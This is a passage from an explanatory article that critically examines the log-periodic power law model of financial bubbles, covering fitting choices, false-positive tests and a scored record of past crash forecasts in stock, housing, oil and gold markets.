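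An error of 20 days with 60 days left is better than the 30 days that Brée and colleagues found. But Sornette and colleagues used noise that was independent from day to day, so errors largely cancelled out over 240 days. Persistent noise can push the price away from the curve for weeks and look like a change in trend. Sornette and colleagues cite evidence that real deviations persist, so Brée and colleagues' earlier test is more realistic.

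To preserve this persistence, they propose cutting the deviations from the fitted curve into blocks of, say, 25 days, shuffling the blocks, adding them back to the curve and fitting the result again. Repeating this many times shows how much t_c varies when the noise has a realistic structure over periods of up to about a month.

### Intervals from the likelihood

Another approach is to ask how well each possible critical time explains the data. The analyst fixes t_c at one date, finds the best values of all the other parameters, and records the remaining error. Doing this for every date gives a profile of the error. If the deviations are independent and bell-shaped, the profile converts into a likelihood, a measure of how well each date accounts for the observed prices:

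likelihood of t_c is proportional to (smallest squared error at that t_c)^(−N/2).

Filimonov and colleagues divide the likelihood of each candidate end date by the highest likelihood and keep every date with a ratio above 5%. They also correct for uncertainty in the other parameters, which the simple profile likelihood treats as known. The 5% cutoff is a convention and does not mean that the interval has a 95% chance of containing the end of the bubble.

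Their example is the Shanghai Composite on 12 June 2015, the day it peaked. With a window of 180 calendar days, critical times of 18 June and 8 July fitted almost equally well, with squared errors of 0.0604 and 0.0597. The later date fitted better under the simple profile, and the earlier date fitted slightly better under the corrected one. A forecaster who relied on the least-squares date would have expected the bubble to end on 8 July, by which time the index had already fallen 32% to the first clear low of the crash.

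In the same example, the fit for 18 June had ω = 5.85, so a strict lower limit of 6 would have rejected it. But its plausible range for ω was 5.47 to 6.07, which overlaps the permitted values. Filimonov and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting a fit only if its whole plausible range lies outside the filter. This keeps more credible scenarios but also lets more fits through.

In an artificial series with little noise, Filimonov and colleagues could not identify t_c 192 or 161 days ahead, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. From about 130 days ahead, fits to windows longer than 300 to 400 days began to give the true date, and fits to shorter windows did so later. On real prices, different window lengths still gave different dates, which they attribute to the curve being only an approximation. The intervals do not include that source of error, and they are probably also too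 narrow because they are calculated as if the deviations were independent.

### When did the bubble start?

The window's start date affects the shape the curve has to match. Sornette and colleagues give an example from the S&P 500. When the fit began in January 1980, the curve followed prices until about 1985 but was completely out of phase for the two years before the 1987 crash. When it began in July 1985, the curve followed prices up to the peak but missed the earlier years. They needed a more complicated formula, with additional parameters, to fit the whole period.

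Researchers once chose the start date by hand, usually at the lowest price since the previous crash. But Brée and colleagues note that in one study of eight Hang Seng bubbles, half of the start dates were later than the low point.

Choosing the window with the smallest error does not work, because a flexible curve fits a short stretch of data more easily than a long one. The standard correction divides the squared error by the number of days minus the number of parameters. Demos and Sornette found that this still favours the shortest windows, so they estimate how fast the corrected error rises with window length and subtract that trend.

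Suppose the corrected errors are 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7 for windows of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 days. The 100-day window has the smallest error, but the error rises by an average of 1 for every extra 100 days. Subtracting this trend leaves 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The 300-day window now has the smallest error, meaning it fits best for its length, so the bubble's estimated start is 300 days ago.

Demos and Sornette tested the method on 20,000 artificial series in which the slope of a straight line doubled halfway through, and it located the change correctly. On an artificial LPPLS bubble, its early estimates of the start date were within about two months of the true one, and it identified the correct month as the end of the bubble approached. For the S&P 500, it dated the start of the bubble that ended in 1987 to March 1984 and the start of the subprime bubble to August 2003.

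Nobody knows when those real bubbles began, so Demos and Sornette could only judge whether the dates looked sensible on a chart. The method also picks a best-fitting start date even when there is no bubble. Its advantage is that the analyst no longer picks the date by eye. The confidence indicator instead uses all the starting dates. This makes it less dependent on any single date, but it also mixes windows that include years of calm with windows that begin in the middle of the boom.

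### Machine learning and news

Analysts can also train a neural network to estimate the parameters. They generate many LPPLS curves with known values of t_c, m and ω, add noise, and adjust the network until it recovers those values from the noisy series. The trained network can then estimate the parameters for a new price history without a new search. Success on artificial curves shows only that the network can recover the parameters when a price follows the formula. The training also depends on the type of noise added, so training on independent noise would not prepare the network for the persistent deviations of real prices.

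Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, use a neural network for a different task. They begin with the gap between the logarithm of the price and a fitted LPPLS curve, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Then they add two measures based on news. One is the company's share of all articles about a reference group of firms, which they call hype, and the other is the average tone of the articles, from −1 for pessimistic to 1 for optimistic. When the price is above the curve,

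bubble score = scaled gap + α1 × hype + α2 × tone,

where α1 and α2 are weights. When the price is below the curve, they subtract the hype term instead, so heavy coverage makes the score more negative. The network takes in prices, trading volume, valuation ratios, news measures and expected market volatility, and predicts the score for each of the next five trading days.

Cao and colleagues report an average return of 34.13% a year in a test on American shares from 2018 to 2024. Their charts for two companies also show fewer brief signals when news is added than when the price gap is used alone. The news measures may well add information, since a price curve cannot show why people are buying.

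But the score measures something different from a qualified LPPLS fit. A price that followed a sharply accelerating curve exactly would have a gap of zero, smaller than that of a price slightly above a gentle curve. Cao and colleagues also train the network to predict a score they constructed themselves, so accurate predictions would not show that high scores correspond to bubbles. They acknowledge that a company such as Nvidia may have grown faster than exponentially between 2018 and 2022 because of its earnings and innovation.

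*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether artificial intelligence is in a financial bubble, considers the approach relevant because hype affects hiring and investment as well as share prices. It also warns about how the labels are made and about trading rules that fit past data too closely and may not work in other sectors.

### What the analyst can choose

Two researchers can both say that they applied the LPPLS model to the same index and still reach different conclusions. Besides the filters, they have to decide on

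- the price or its logarithm;
- calendar days, which count weekends, or trading days, which skip them;
- the shortest and longest windows, and the spacing between them;
- how far ahead t_c may lie;
- the basic formula or a version with additional oscillations;
- the search program and when it stops;
- the indicator reading that counts as a warning;
- what must happen afterwards, and how soon, for the warning to count as correct.

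Some of these technical choices can change how many fits qualify. *Bubble Prediction of Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (2022), which applies the model to a type of digital collectible, uses a program that stops searching a window once it finds a curve that passes the filters. The program's results vary from run to run. A program that finds the best curve before applying the filters could reject the same window.

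With only three options for each of the eight choices, there are 6,561 possible procedures, and some will match past crashes by luck. A result is therefore more convincing if the researchers fixed their choices before they saw the outcome. Shu and Zhu call their indicator's performance on the CSI 300 "outstanding", and they calculate each reading only from prices up to that day. But they take their filters from earlier studies of the Chinese bubbles that ended in 2007, 2009 and 2015, the same three that their indicator detects.

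## How often does the method see a bubble where there is none?

Shu and Zhu's indicator detected three well-known Chinese bubbles, but a method that always gave a warning would have detected them too. To judge a warning, an investor also needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the method gives a warning when there is no bubble.

Suppose an analyst examines 1,000 periods, 50 of which contain a bubble, and the method detects 30 of the 50. If the false-positive rate is 0.2%, the other 950 periods produce about two false warnings, so 30 of the 32 warnings are correct. If the rate is 10%, they produce 95 false warnings, and only about a quarter of all warnings are correct.

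Researchers measure the false-positive rate on artificial prices that contain no bubble, because nobody agrees on which periods of real prices were free of bubbles. They generate perhaps 1,000 series from a null model, which produces prices without a bubble, then fit the curve to each and count how many pass as bubbles. A close fit is not enough to pass. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, R², a common measure of fit, was high whether or not the data contained genuine log-periodic oscillations.

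### Making prices without bubbles

Lin and colleagues fitted a GARCH model, in which calm and turbulent spells alternate, to the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008. Each day's return is 0.054% plus a random shock, and the variance of the shock depends on the day before:

variance today = 0.00000051 + 0.07 × (yesterday's shock)² + 0.926 × (yesterday's variance).

Volatility, the square root of the variance, is roughly the size of a typical daily move. If volatility is 1% and the price falls 5%, volatility rises to about 1.6% the next day. The extra variance takes about 170 trading days to halve.

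Resampling needs no such formula. The researcher draws at random from the real returns, allowing repeats, and compounds the draws into a new price history. Returns of 1%, −2% and 3% might become 3%, 3% and −2%. The new history has rises and falls of realistic sizes, but their order is random.

Expected growth is constant in both models, so any acceleration is due to chance. Resampling keeps the extreme days in real prices but loses the turbulent periods, which GARCH preserves only as well as its formula can reproduce them.

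The choice matters because a filter can work on one kind of artificial price and fail on another. The three-cycle rule excluded S-shaped and exponential growth but let through most of the smooth power laws and pure noise in the network study. Likewise, the oscillations in Tehran share prices looked significant against independent noise but not against noise that carried over from day to day. For one of the two bubbles, *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* could not rule out frequent extreme values either.

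Neither GARCH simulation nor resampling tests a method on prices that accelerate because fundamental value does. A method could have a very low false-positive rate on both and still mistake a justified price rise for a bubble.

### The 0.2% claim

Lin and colleagues fitted the LPPLS curve to 2,000 GARCH series. Half were 1,500 days long and the rest between 750 and 1,500. To count as a bubble, a fit had to show an accelerating rise, meet the same limits on m and ω that Filimonov and colleagues use, and pass the strict damping condition on the size of the oscillations. The search also limited t_c to at most one year after the last price.

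Only three series met these conditions, or 0.1% of the fixed-length series and 0.2% of the others. Because the count is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.44%.

They then examined 563 windows of the real S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008, each 750 trading days long and starting 25 days after the one before. Fourteen windows, or 2.5%, met the conditions, more than ten times the rate in the artificial data. But these 14 windows represent only five episodes. Neighbouring windows share 97% of their prices, and only about 20 windows would fit in the whole period without overlapping.

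Lin and colleagues also tested the residuals, which are the gaps between the logarithm of the price and the fitted curve. Their model assumes that these gaps tend to close, and the Dickey-Fuller test checks this with the equation

change in the gap = δ × yesterday's gap + noise.

If δ is zero, the gap follows a random walk, which statisticians call a unit root. If δ is −0.03, the gap tends to close by 3% a day. The test statistic is the estimate of δ divided by its standard error, so a strongly negative value is evidence that the gap closes. The analyst rejects the random walk and calls the residuals stationary if the statistic is below −2.57, the conventional threshold at the 1% level. All 14 windows passed this test too.

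### What counts as a crash?

Lin and colleagues concluded that false positives were very rare in the real data too, because all 14 windows preceded "well-known crashes". Brée and colleagues checked this by defining a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks. They found 12 such crashes in the period, but only two matched the five episodes.

| End of the qualifying windows | Windows | Crash by the 15% definition? |
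|---|---|---|
| April to July 1987 | 3 | Yes, from 25 August 1987 |
| February 1994 | 1 | No |
| March to October 1997 | 6 | No |
| April to June 1998 | 3 | Yes, from 17 July 1998 |
| September 1999 | 1 | No |

By this definition, eight of the 14 windows were false alarms, and the method missed ten crashes. The misses count less against the method, since the theory does not claim to cover crashes caused by sudden news. The number of false alarms depends on how strictly one judges them. Lin and colleagues connect the 1999 window with the internet bubble that ended in early 2000, and the group's definition of a bubble allows for a slow decline. The 1994 episode is harder to defend, and their abstract omits it from its list of bubbles the model correctly identified.

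The diagnosis could also change within weeks. The market peaked on 25 August 1987, but the windows ending in mid-August and mid-September are not on the list. Yet in a separate test with windows ending on 30 September, the curve met the conditions for all 32 starting dates from March 1984 onwards.

### Eleven crashes in Hong Kong

In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2010) applied a fixed definition of a crash to the Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. The index had to reach its highest level in 262 weekdays and then lose 25% within 60 weekdays. The eight crashes that Johansen and Sornette had studied met this definition, and so did three others, in 1981, 2000 and 2007. It was hard to justify why Johansen and Sornette had left out 1981, because a definition strict enough to exclude it would also have excluded some of their eight.

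They refitted the curve to the run-up before each crash and compared the results with published ranges of 0.15 to 0.51 for m and 4.8 to 7.9 for ω. By their count, seven of the 11 best fits had acceptable values. That includes 1971, when ω was about 4.3 and so slightly too low. The other four were

- 1973, with m = 0.26 and ω = 1.45;
- 1980, with m = 0.01 and ω = 7.51;
- 1981, with m = 2.41 and ω = 3.02;
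- 2000, with m = 1.00 and ω = 18.35.

The ranges are narrow, extending only one standard deviation either side of the average for past bubbles, so seven out of 11 is a better result than it sounds. If m and ω vary independently and follow bell curves, only about 47% of bubbles, or five out of 11, should fall inside both ranges. The crashes of 1981, 2000 and 2007 are more informative because they were not used to set the ranges, and only 2007 fitted.

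For 1980 and 2000, Brée and Joseph also found curves with acceptable values and a typical error only about 5% larger than the best fit's. Accepting near-best fits, as Sornette and colleagues recommend, therefore raises the number of successes from seven to nine. Sornette and colleagues also objected that Brée and Joseph fitted the price itself, when a crash defined as a percentage fall requires fitting the logarithm of the price. Brée and Joseph shared this reservation but used the price to match the original studies.

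The Hang Seng test starts from crashes, so it can measure how many the method misses but not how many false alarms it raises. Brée and Joseph planned to test whether the parameters distinguish crashes from other periods, but only if the fits to known crashes held up. They cite a test of missed crashes by Graf v. Bothmer and Meister on the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. Of 229 three-year windows followed by a crash within a year, the parameters gave a warning in 65, or 28%.

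### A 1% test that rejects 85% of the time

Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, describes the study by Lin and colleagues as the only extensive examination of false positives before his own. His target was the residual test, which other researchers had adopted as evidence of a bubble. He used monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2022 and daily data from 1980 to 1986, and repeated the following procedure 1,000 times for each:

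1. Draw returns at random from the real ones until the new series is as long as the original.
2. Compound them into an artificial price history.
3. Fit the LPPLS curve, with the same parameter limits and starting values as for the real data.
4. Apply the Dickey-Fuller test to the residuals.

A test at the 1% level should reject its null hypothesis in about 1% of these series, but it did so in 84.8% of the monthly ones and 82.8% of the daily ones. Statisticians call this gap between the stated and actual error rates size distortion.

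The simulations also give the correct thresholds. If only 1% of artificial series have a statistic below −5.24, then −5.24 is the 1% threshold for that procedure. Grobys compared the real data with these thresholds and did the same for gold futures from December 2015 to November 2024.

| | S&P 500, monthly | S&P 500, daily | Gold, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series rejected at the "1%" level | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
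| Artificial series rejected at the "5%" level | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Corrected 1% threshold | −5.24 | −5.19 | −5.05 |
| Median statistic in artificial series | −3.42 | −3.33 | −3.30 |
| Statistic in real data | −3.23 | −2.62 | −4.62 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.596 | 0.813 | 0.058 |

By the conventional threshold of −2.57, all three real series show a bubble pattern. The corrected p-values give the share of random artificial series with a statistic at least as negative as the real one. For the S&P 500, most of the artificial series looked more like bubbles than the real series did. Gold was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%.

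The distortion comes from fitting the curve before running the test. A random walk can stay far above its starting point for years, but least squares runs the curve through the middle of the data, so the gaps above and below it cancel out. A curve that can also bend and oscillate will follow the larger swings of a random walk, and the remaining gap between price and curve crosses zero repeatedly. In the test, these crossings count as evidence that something pulls the price back to the curve, but they result from fitting the curve to the price.

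Statisticians already correct for simpler versions of this problem. The standard 1% threshold is about −2.6 for a series tested as it stands, −3.4 if the test also estimates an average, and −4.0 if it estimates a straight-line trend as well. The LPPLS curve has seven parameters, so a threshold of about −5.2 fits this pattern.

Drawing returns one at a time breaks up turbulent periods, which could make the artificial prices too simple. To check this, Grobys repeated the monthly test with blocks of consecutive returns, averaging 13 months in length. The median statistic was −3.25 instead of −3.42, and the conclusion did not change. A conventional explosive-root test on resampled prices also rejected too often, but by a much smaller margin.

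### Which results does this undermine?

The finding most directly affects studies that treat stationary residuals as evidence of a bubble, including the one by Lin and colleagues. They state that the residuals of most of their GARCH series were not stationary. Their table reports that the test did not reject the random walk in about 94% of series at the 1% level and 73% at the 0.1% level. These figures must be mislabeled, because a stricter level makes rejection harder and should therefore raise the share of series without a rejection. If they are actually rejection rates, the test rejected the random walk in about 94% of bubble-free GARCH series at the 1% level, which agrees with Grobys.

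The same labels appear on the S&P 500 results, where the corresponding figure is 96%. If those are also rejection rates, nearly every window passed at the 1% level, so it is not surprising that all 14 qualifying windows did. The low rate of 0.2% comes almost entirely from the conditions on the parameters.

Lin and colleagues applied the residual test to seven more run-ups and found all of them significant at the 1% level or better. Grobys's corrected thresholds for daily S&P 500 data are −4.38 at the 10% level, −4.69 at 5% and −5.19 at 1%. An exact comparison would need new simulations for each market and window length, but even a rough comparison with these thresholds makes the seven results look less significant.

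| Market and end of the data | Dickey-Fuller statistic | Significant with Grobys's thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100, May 1998 | −4.89 | At 5% |
| S&P 500, April 1998 | −4.59 | At 10% |
| S&P 500, July 2007 | −4.23 | No |
| Shanghai, October 2007 | −3.81 | No |
| Nasdaq, February 2000 | −3.76 | No |
| Hang Seng, July 1997 | −3.48 | No |
| Shenzhen, October 2007 | −2.96 | No |

An insignificant result does not show that there was no bubble. The Nasdaq's rise to early 2000 is on the list, and few people would now deny that it was a bubble. Grobys acknowledges that a single test on a whole sample can easily miss a short burst of acceleration near the end. His daily data also stop 202 trading days before the October 1987 crash, which leaves out the months when the pattern should have been strongest.

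The 84.8% and 0.2% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Grobys confined the search to permitted parameter values, so every random series produced an admissible curve, sometimes with a parameter stuck at its limit. Lin and colleagues instead used the parameters to decide which fits to discard. Sornette and colleagues had already warned against confusing limits on a search with the criteria for diagnosing a bubble. In more than half of Grobys's monthly series, ω was below 6, so Lin and colleagues' filter would have rejected them.

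The confidence indicator also relies mainly on parameter filters, so Grobys did not test it directly. But his result affects versions whose filters include a residual test, such as the one in *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021). The residual test probably removes few random series there, so the other filters have to remove most of them.

*The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) reports that the indicator for the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of American shares, reached 11.2% (14 of 125 windows) on 20 February 2020, and calls the detected bubble pattern reliable. To check how unusual such a reading is, a researcher could resample the index's returns many times, calculate the indicator for every day of each artificial history, and count the days on which it reaches 11.2%.

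Even without that simulation, the false-positive rate for single windows limits how often the indicator can give high readings on bubble-free prices. The average reading on such prices equals the average share of windows that pass the filters. If that share is 0.2%, readings of 11.2% or more can occur on at most 1.8% of days (0.2/11.2), because more frequent readings that high would push the average above 0.2%. But Lin and colleagues obtained their rate with windows of at least 750 days, while the indicator also uses much shorter ones, which are easier to fit. If 2% of windows pass by chance, the limit rises to 18% of days.

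## Which forecasts were made before the event, and what happened?

The table includes only forecasts dated before the event they concern, because a fit to past prices can benefit from hindsight in the choice of index, window or filter. This safeguard works only if the date is certain, and the table marks forecasts that were private. Much of the group's case up to 2009 comes from *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009). In it, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, including Sornette, claim a series of successes and concede one failure, which the economists Thomas Lux and Barkley Rosser had already criticised.

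| Market | Date and place | Prediction | Outcome | Dispute or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese government bonds | May 1995, private | Crash in August 1995 | No sudden crash, but a decline later | Johansen counts the decline as a crash; the fund that bet on it does not |
| S&P 500 | 18 September 1997, Belgian magazine | Crash in the autumn | Sharp fall in late October | The index hit a new high about a month later |
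| Nikkei | January 1999, journal | Upturn along a fitted curve | Followed the curve for over two years | The verdict is the forecasters' own |
| US shares, long run | 2001, journal | Singularity in 2052 ± 10 years | Not yet due | Growth has not clearly accelerated since |
| S&P 500 | August 2002, journal and website | Continuing decline | Recovery in 2003 | Lux and Rosser call it a failure, and the group agrees |
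| UK houses | 2003, online and journal | End of the bubble, which the group dates to mid-2004 | Growth slowed, but prices rose until 2007 | A slowdown is not a peak in prices |
| US houses | June 2005, online | Peak in mid-2006 | Peak in mid-2006 | Little |
| Shanghai shares | September 2007, private until 18 October | End in early 2008 | Peak on 16 October 2007 | The peak came before the announcement |
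| Oil | June 2008, online | Peak between 17 May and 14 July | Peak on 3 July | The range comes from a later re-analysis |
| Shanghai shares | 10 July 2009, online | End on 17–27 July, or more broadly 10 July–10 August | Peak on 4 August | Only the broader range was right |
| Shanghai shares | 2015, "real-time" according to the group | End of the bubble | Peak on 12 June 2015 | Sornette's summary gives no forecast date or range |
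| Gold | December 2024, journal | Critical time of 6 October 2029 | Peak on 29 January 2026, then a 37% fall | The curve missed both the surge and the fall |

### A bet on Japanese bonds

In May 1995, Sornette privately told Jean-Pierre Aguilar of the French trading firm CFM that Japanese government bonds were heading for a crash. The firm spent $1 million, less than 1% of the money it managed, on put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so pay off only if the market price falls below it. The crash did not happen, and the firm avoided a loss only by trading carefully.

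Laloux and colleagues, who included Aguilar, published the story of the earlier unsuccessful attempt because Sornette and his co-authors had publicised a winning bet on the October 1997 fall without mentioning it. Laloux's group argued that one apparent success in at least two attempts is not statistically significant.

Johansen disputed their account on two points. The first was the date. The fund had written that it bought the options in early May for a crash at the end of that month. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues concede that the trades began on 13 July, more than two months later than they had written, and that the forecast was for August.

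Johansen also argued that the bonds did crash, but more slowly. Their later drawdown was larger than he expected from a curve fitted to ordinary drawdowns. The fund answered that the curve had no convincing theory behind it, and that large falls are common enough in markets for this one to be unremarkable. The drawdown was also smaller than the rise just before it. Bonds can also fall quickly. On 8 and 9 October 1998, German bond futures had daily losses 6.7 and 5.2 times the size of a typical move, comparable to the worst days for American shares in that decade.

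Johansen's reading is consistent with the theory, which allows a bubble to end in a slow decline. But an option expires on a fixed date, so its owner gains nothing from a decline that comes too late or too gradually. If any later decline counts as a success, it is also hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

### October 1997 and the missing trough

The 1997 forecast is unusually easy to check because doing so requires only the dates of the market's main troughs. Laloux and colleagues identify five in the S&P 500 between 1994 and October 1997. If the oscillations are log-periodic, each gap between troughs should be the same fraction of the previous gap.

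| Gap between troughs | Trading days | Ratio to previous gap |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 403 | – |
| Second to third | 182 | 0.45 |
| Third to fourth (August 1997) | 97 | 0.53 |
| Fourth to fifth (October 1997) | 44 | 0.45 |
| Fifth to sixth | about 20 expected | no trough came |

After the August trough, an analyst could estimate the date of the next one from the first three gaps between troughs. Multiplying the latest gap, 97 trading days, by the two known ratios between successive gaps gives 44 to 52 trading days, which put the next trough around the end of October. It came after 44 days. Marcel Ausloos, Nicolas Vandewalle and colleagues in Liège had announced a forecast in the magazine *Tendances* on 18 September. Laloux and colleagues also did the trough calculation but thought the evidence was too weak to bet on, and later called this a missed opportunity.

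The same arithmetic predicted another trough about 20 trading days later, at the end of November, and perhaps one more nine days after that. Neither occurred. Laloux and colleagues consider this fatal, because the critical time is the point at which the troughs accumulate, and without further troughs there is no such point. One missing trough might be due to noise, which matters more as the gaps shrink to a few weeks.

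The October fall came before the predicted end of the bubble. With ratios between 0.45 and 0.53, all the gaps after October add up to another 36 to 50 trading days, so the singularity would have fallen between mid-December 1997 and early January 1998. The rule correctly dated a trough before the singularity. The S&P 500 rebounded strongly the day after the October fall and reached a new high about a month later.

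The constant ratio also depends on which troughs are counted. Hong Kong's index had deep troughs on the same five dates, but it had at least two other obvious ones between the first and the second, and including them breaks the pattern. The winning bet was also less remarkable than it sounds, because its five-to-one payout implied about a 20% chance of such a fall if the options were fairly priced.

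Gluzman and Yukalov, two other physicists who used a related method, also reported predicting the October fall. They then forecast a 13% drop in the S&P 500 for March 1998, but the index rose 5%. When Laloux and colleagues applied the method to prices since 1990, its average error was 5.8% to 12.3%, depending on how many months of data it used. Assuming that next month's price would equal this month's gave an average error of 2.8%.

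### Forecasts of falling markets

Two of the best-known forecasts concern what happens after a bubble. Johansen and Sornette proposed that a market can decline along the same curve run backwards, with swings that grow longer instead of shorter. They called this an antibubble. In the formula, the time remaining until t_c becomes the time elapsed since t_c:

ln p = A + B (t − t_c)^m + C (t − t_c)^m cos[ω ln(t − t_c) + φ].

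The critical time is now in the past and marks the start of the decline. The formula doesn't give an end date for the decline, so a forecaster has to decide separately when to stop trusting the curve.

In January 1999, Johansen and Sornette forecast that the Nikkei would reverse its nine-year decline. They published the forecast in advance, and Zhou and Sornette write in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market “Antibubble”* that the index then followed the predicted path for more than two years. But the curve came from a third-order version of the formula, with additional parameters to cover the long period, and the assessment comes from the research group that made the forecast.

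In August 2002, Sornette and Zhou applied the method to the S&P 500, which had been falling for two years, and forecast that the decline would continue. They updated the forecast monthly on a website. The market recovered in 2003.

Zhou and Sornette then worked out how to tell that an antibubble was over. They took prices up to 15 August 2003 and generated 1,000 six-month continuations in which the pattern persisted and 1,000 in which prices followed a random walk. They refitted the curve to each and recorded how far its parameters moved. With the real prices for the next six months, almost all the parameters moved much further than in the continuations where the pattern persisted. Zhou and Sornette concluded that the antibubble had ended in dollar terms, and that such a diagnosis takes three to six months.

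They also argued that the antibubble was continuing for European investors, because the dollar had fallen and American shares had recovered much less in euros or pounds. This may make economic sense, but they tried eight units of account, including gold, silver and the yen, and by their own description only the euro and the pound gave clearly better fits. Even the euro's better fit is doubtful, because with the more flexible version of the curve the typical error was larger in euros (0.0449) than in dollars (0.0434). In mid-2004 they also saw the antibubble continuing in the main share indexes of London, Paris and Frankfurt, but all three rose strongly over the next three years.

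Jiang and colleagues respond to the failure by arguing that predicting the end of a bubble differs from predicting how long a decline will last. They do not claim that the change of currency turned the failure into a success. They compare predicting a bubble's end to estimating when a baby will be born, and predicting a decline's length to predicting a death in old age from medical records. They therefore want separate records for the two kinds of forecast. This is reasonable, because only the bubble formula contains an end date. Separating them removes the failure from the record of bubble forecasts, which matters most to them, but it also removes the Nikkei success.

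### Houses and oil

The group's strongest case may be American housing. In 2003, Zhou and Sornette found a bubble in British house prices but not in American ones. In June 2005 they posted a paper online in which they diagnosed a bubble in the United States and predicted that it would end around the middle of 2006. National house prices peaked at about that time.

The British forecast is harder to score. Jiang and colleagues count it as a correct prediction of a peak in mid-2004. House prices grew much more slowly after that, so the forecast was right if a bubble ends when price growth stops accelerating. But prices kept rising until 2007, and a family that sold in 2004 to avoid a crash would have missed three more years of gains.

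Yan and colleagues report an 80% range of 17 May to 14 July 2008 for the end of the oil bubble. The price peaked on 3 July and began its steep fall on 11 July, both inside the range. The group had made its original analysis public in June, but it calculated the published range after the crash, using data up to 23 May. The researchers varied the first day of the data window from April 2003 to January 2008 and kept only fits with a critical time less than six months ahead. That limit rules out a distant end to the bubble by assumption, which makes a near-term peak look more certain than the fits alone would. The range also starts six days before the data end.

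Even so, a range of two months that contains the turning point of a major commodity is a respectable result.

### Three bubbles in Shanghai

Zhou and Sornette analysed Chinese shares in early September 2007 and concluded that a bubble would end in early 2008. Sornette announced this on 18 October at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm. The fund managers told him this was impossible because the Chinese government would not allow a crash before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. The Shanghai index had peaked two days before he spoke and later fell by more than 70%.

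Jiang and colleagues present this as a successful advance prediction. They describe what followed the announcement using an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, which peaked on 2 November, fell 25% by 22 November and eventually lost 77%. Sornette was right about the danger, which the professionals in the room badly misjudged. But his forecast of the date was late for Shanghai and named the wrong months for both markets.

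The 2009 forecast is much better documented. On 10 July, researchers from the group and from the bank BNP Paribas Fortis posted the paper *The Chinese Equity Bubble: Ready to Burst*. They had fitted the model to the Shanghai index ten times, using data that ended on 9 July and start dates 15 days apart. The middle 60% of the critical times were between 17 and 27 July, and all ten were between 10 July and 10 August. The index had its steepest daily drop in eight months on 29 July, rebounded to a peak on 4 August, and lost 22% in August, the largest fall among the 89 national indexes that Bloomberg tracked.

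Jiang and colleagues later gave the broader range an 80% probability, although the original paper calls it the range of all ten dates. Neither figure is a tested probability. An unpublished update with data to 14 July narrowed the "80%" range to 19 July–3 August, which ended one day before the peak.

These are small errors for a forecast made less than four weeks before the peak. Two teams using slightly different fitting procedures also reached similar results, which shows that others can reproduce the method. The main reservation is that Shanghai had been the best-performing of the 89 markets in the first half of the year, so an observer with no model might also have picked it as likely to fall sharply, though probably not in that month.

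The claim for 2015 rests on a paper by Sornette and colleagues that is, according to its title, both a real-time prediction and a post-mortem. Scoring this forecast the same way as the 2009 one requires the original announcement, with its date and forecast range, because researchers writing a post-mortem can select the fits that turned out best.

### A singularity around 2052

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette fitted the curve to American share prices from 1790 to 1999 and obtained a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They found the same date for world population. *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market* (Grobys, 2023) repeated the fit with monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2022. The best fit put the singularity in June 2050, with a 95% interval from December 2043 to December 2050. Grobys concludes that the singularity is due significantly earlier than Johansen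 and Sornette thought.

About 85% of the years in the new sample were already in the old one, so similar answers are to be expected and are not confirmation from 23 years of new data. The original forecast's ten-year margin comfortably includes 2050, which undercuts the claim that the date has moved significantly. This monthly series also later failed Grobys's own corrected residual test.

A simpler check is whether growth has kept accelerating. Sornette puts the average growth of the Dow Jones index at about 3% a year before 1930 and 7% from 1930 to 2000. Grobys suggests that growth then rose to more than 20% a year between February 2009 and December 2019. But in his figures the index rises from 9,881 to 32,961, which is about 12% a year compounded, and his period starts at the bottom of a crash, which raises the rate. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2022, the Dow grew a little under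 5% a year. That period starts near the top of a bubble, so it is too harsh a test, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

World population gives the forecast even less support, because its growth rate has been falling for decades. If population and share prices were approaching a common singularity, this slowdown also casts doubt on the date forecast for shares.

### Gold

A large price movement followed a more recent forecast much sooner. In *Is gold in the process of a bubble formation?*, published in December 2024, Grobys fitted the curve to gold futures from their low of $1,054 in December 2015 to 11 June 2024, when the price was about $2,320. The best fit put the critical time on 6 October 2029. Ten other searches gave dates no later than 5 November 2029, an interval he calls surprisingly narrow.

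The searches used the same prices and differed only in their starting value for ω, so their agreement on the date shows only that the search is stable. The prices they implied at the critical time differed widely. The best fit implied about $14,300 an ounce, and another with almost the same error implied about $44,600. In the best fit, ω was exactly 15, the highest value the search allowed. Other researchers use a filter of 6 to 13, which would have rejected this fit.

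The calendar date also appears to contain an error. The fit places the critical time 1,936 trading days after the data end, which Grobys converts to 5.3 years by counting 364 trading days to the year. At the usual 250 trading days a year, it is about 7.7 years, which moves the critical time to early 2032. Grobys describes the sample's 2,147 trading days as about 8.6 years, but they would last only 5.9 years at the rate he uses in the main calculation. In his tests on older gold bubbles, he counts 250 days to the year.

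Those tests used data that stopped well before known peaks in the gold price. The estimated dates were 47 days late for the December 1974 peak and 63 days early for the January 1980 peak. Grobys reports an average error of eight days, but only because the early and late errors partly cancel out; ignoring direction, the average error is 55 days. A third fit, to data up to September 2006, put the end of the bubble in March 2007, but gold kept rising until August 2011.

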